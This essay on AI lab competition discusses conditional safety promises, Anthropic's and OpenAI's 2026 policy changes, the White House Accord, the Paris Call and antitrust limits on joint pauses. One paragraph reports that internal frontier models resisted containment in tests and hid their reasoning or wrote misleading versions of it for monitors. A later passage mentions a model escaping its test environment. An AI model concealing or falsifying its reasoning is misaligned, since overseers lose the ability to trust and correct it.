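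### How a conditional promise works

A lab can make the industry safer even if it promises to be careful only when its rivals are. Suppose each lab chooses to be careful or fast, and one lab's payoffs are as follows.

| | All rivals are careful | At least one rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The lab is fast | 2 | 1 |

In a simple model, every lab does best when all the labs are careful, and each then gets a payoff of 3. A careful lab with a fast rival gets nothing, while a fast lab gets 2 if its rivals are all careful and 1 otherwise. If a lab thinks its rivals will all be careful with probability p, it expects 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p) from being fast, so it does better by being careful if p is more than one half. A rival's credible promise to be careful raises p, and a rival that expects the lab to be careful has more reason to be careful itself.

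Whether the lab holds back depends heavily on how many rivals it has. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 64% with two rivals, 51% with three and 41% with four. The lab would hold back with two or three rivals and race with four. In practice, a challenger two years behind would hardly matter, but one a few months behind could.

If each lab promises to be careful only once the others are, they can all keep racing without breaking a promise, because each can truthfully say that the others aren't being careful yet. The promise would be even weaker if a fast lab got a payoff of 4 when its rivals were careful. It would then gain by speeding up whatever they did, so restraint would last only if the others could detect a breach and respond to it.

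Anthropic decides for itself whether its conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The conditions are also hard to meet. OpenAI's best model is close behind Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. There is also no strong evidence that every competitor has contained catastrophic risk. For example, the card for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 reports no tests of whether the model would evade monitoring. That leaves the commitment to copy affordable safeguards, which doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

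OpenAI's provision requires it to stay safer than the rival it cites. That is a low standard if the rival has published its model's weights, because users can cheaply remove most of the model's refusals. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk is therefore the more important limit, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it is keeping that promise too.

### Signs of strain in late 2026

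On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. Days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

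Anthropic wrote its original pause commitment for this kind of event. Before February, the company would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Under version 3.0, when AI can speed up research this much, Anthropic will instead keep and analyze records of all critical development activity, look for much stronger ways to protect its models from theft, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic says it has revised the policy several times since, reaching version 3.3 by May 26.

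Eight days after the filing, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February policy change. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the statement is better evidence of damage to Anthropic's reputation than of any particular safety failure.

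In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, those models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

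Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep frontier models in-house and sell only products built with them. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In the responses Mills published, neither company disputed the account. But the sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a count of how many employees share these fears.

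Researchers who have spoken publicly blame the AI race more than any one decision. One of them, Marks, said in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Another, Coxon, quit Anthropic with a warning about the race. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon does not think the company is cutting corners now, but worries that even a careful company could eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind.

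### Whether competition was the cause

Anthropic's explanation is evidence that competition mattered, but companies have an interest in blaming their rivals because it sounds better than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. He also reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless.

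The timing of a policy change is weak evidence that competition caused it, because a rival has nearly always just released a model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month that Anthropic changed its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta published their provisions about rivals within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, but they may not have been reacting to it, since both had promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

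Anthropic changed its commitments partly because risk is hard to measure. In 2024 it dropped its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own, after deciding that this ability did not require stronger safeguards at the level it had chosen. It also doubled the time between full assessments to six months, because its teams were testing too often to do it well. Later, in version 3.0, it replaced detailed lists of future safeguards, which it called too rigid, with a requirement to argue that a model is safe.

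Even so, Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause whenever it could not make a strong argument for safety, regardless of what other companies did. It still promises roughly this if it has a clear lead, so by its own account, close rivals are the reason it doesn't promise this in all cases.

Politics is harder to separate from competition. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A lab with no rivals could slow down without regulation, so the lack of it matters here mainly because the labs compete.

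A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how competition can weaken the effect of a lab's refusal. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. Anthropic's refusal shows that competition doesn't decide everything a lab does, but the company lost a customer and did not keep frontier AI out of those networks.

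Public share sales probably affect what the labs do now more than they affected the February change, which came eight months before Anthropic published its prospectus. Anthropic has since gone public. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Investors would want growth even from a company without close rivals.

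Competition is therefore the best explanation for the conditional wording. There is much less evidence that the new wording has made any model more dangerous. Anthropic still had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+, the same as before it dropped the pause commitment. Both Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for their plans to control AI that is smarter than people, slightly better than any company's grade in December 2025. But the index would probably not reflect a shortcut that nobody outside the company knew about.

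### Delays, limited releases and shared safeguards

Despite strong competition, OpenAI was slowing the release of its frontier model GPT-6 Astra by mid-August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Sam Altman said the company had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That same week, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report.

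OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after a delay of about three weeks and two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. OpenAI said the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first it gave only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities. The delay cost OpenAI sales, and the restriction probably reduced the danger. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped waiting because its safeguards were ready or because a rival was about to launch.

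OpenAI held back another model on September 28, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

Anthropic's decision not to release a stronger internal system it calls Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint. The company described it as one of many exploratory models it never meant to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data, so Anthropic still benefits from it in the race to build the next model.

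OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request. Before the wider release, Claude Fable 5 became available to the public and SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, so the delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage to two competitors selling new models. A government can slow one lab with a request, but the lab will have less reason to agree next time if its rivals gain from the delay.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test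 of factual accuracy. Each company had a commercial interest in finding faults that the other might have missed or played down.

Good practices spread between labs too. OpenAI published a safety framework within three months of Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that they were necessary. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI may have done so only because the two labs' models reached the same level of ability at about the same time, but Anthropic had at least shown that a lab could sell a frontier model with such safeguards.

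### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Labs can also try to coordinate, so that none falls behind by being careful. They tried this twice in the autumn of 2026.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29 | November 9 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
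| Main promises | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down |
| Deadlines | December 31 and January 31 | None |
| Notable absences | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers | Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments |

According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and circulated a draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no legal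 duties, although the signers accept that Congress might later write its measures into law.

The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for those controls by January 31. The final item is worded more weakly, saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

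Finding qualified auditors may be difficult. In February, when Anthropic promised outside reviews of its risk reports, it wrote that no well-established organizations or procedures existed for the work. Its policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. An auditor that depends on AI labs for most of its income would have a reason to be lenient, especially if a lab could switch to a more lenient auditor.

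The accord requires more change from the challengers that signed it than from companies that already follow these practices. Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews and board oversight. An auditor could make a larger difference at SpaceXAI, which named no outside safety testers in its model card for Grok 4.5. But the signers did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop training a model, so a company could meet every deadline and keep racing its competitors. The accord also does not affect Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers whose models American companies can download.

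Trump showed little interest in slowing down or in a wider agreement. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI and said there was no second place in the race with China. The United States and China had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because America was ahead.

The Paris Call includes more countries but asks for less. Its signers accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French group CeSIA says the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The promise to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" lets each company decide when testing is appropriate. The shared alerts could be more useful, because a lab that learns how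 a rival's model escaped its test environment can check its own. Google will be outside that arrangement unless it joins later.

### What competition law allows

The White House Accord also commits its signers to meet regularly and develop common safety standards. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. A promise by all the leading labs to release nothing for six months would look much more like a restriction on output than an agreement to hire auditors or share warnings about dangerous failures would.

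A safety motive may not be enough to justify a joint pause under antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and an industry could not decide otherwise for itself. AI labs would face the same objection.

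Competitors have also cooperated to avoid making their products cleaner or safer. In 1969 the US government settled a case that accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A shared AI safety standard could do similar harm if the labs treated it as the most any of them should do.

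The president's signature does not exempt the companies from these laws. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by pointing out that government officials had known about it and let it continue. Enforcement seems unlikely for now, since the task force's vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. But a later administration could enforce the laws, and states and private companies can bring their own cases.

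These limits make conditional promises more attractive, because a lab can publish one without making an agreement with anyone. American antitrust law also generally protects the labs' right to lobby together for binding rules. If Congress ordered every developer to delay a dangerous model, the companies could comply without coordinating, and each would know that its American rivals had to wait too.
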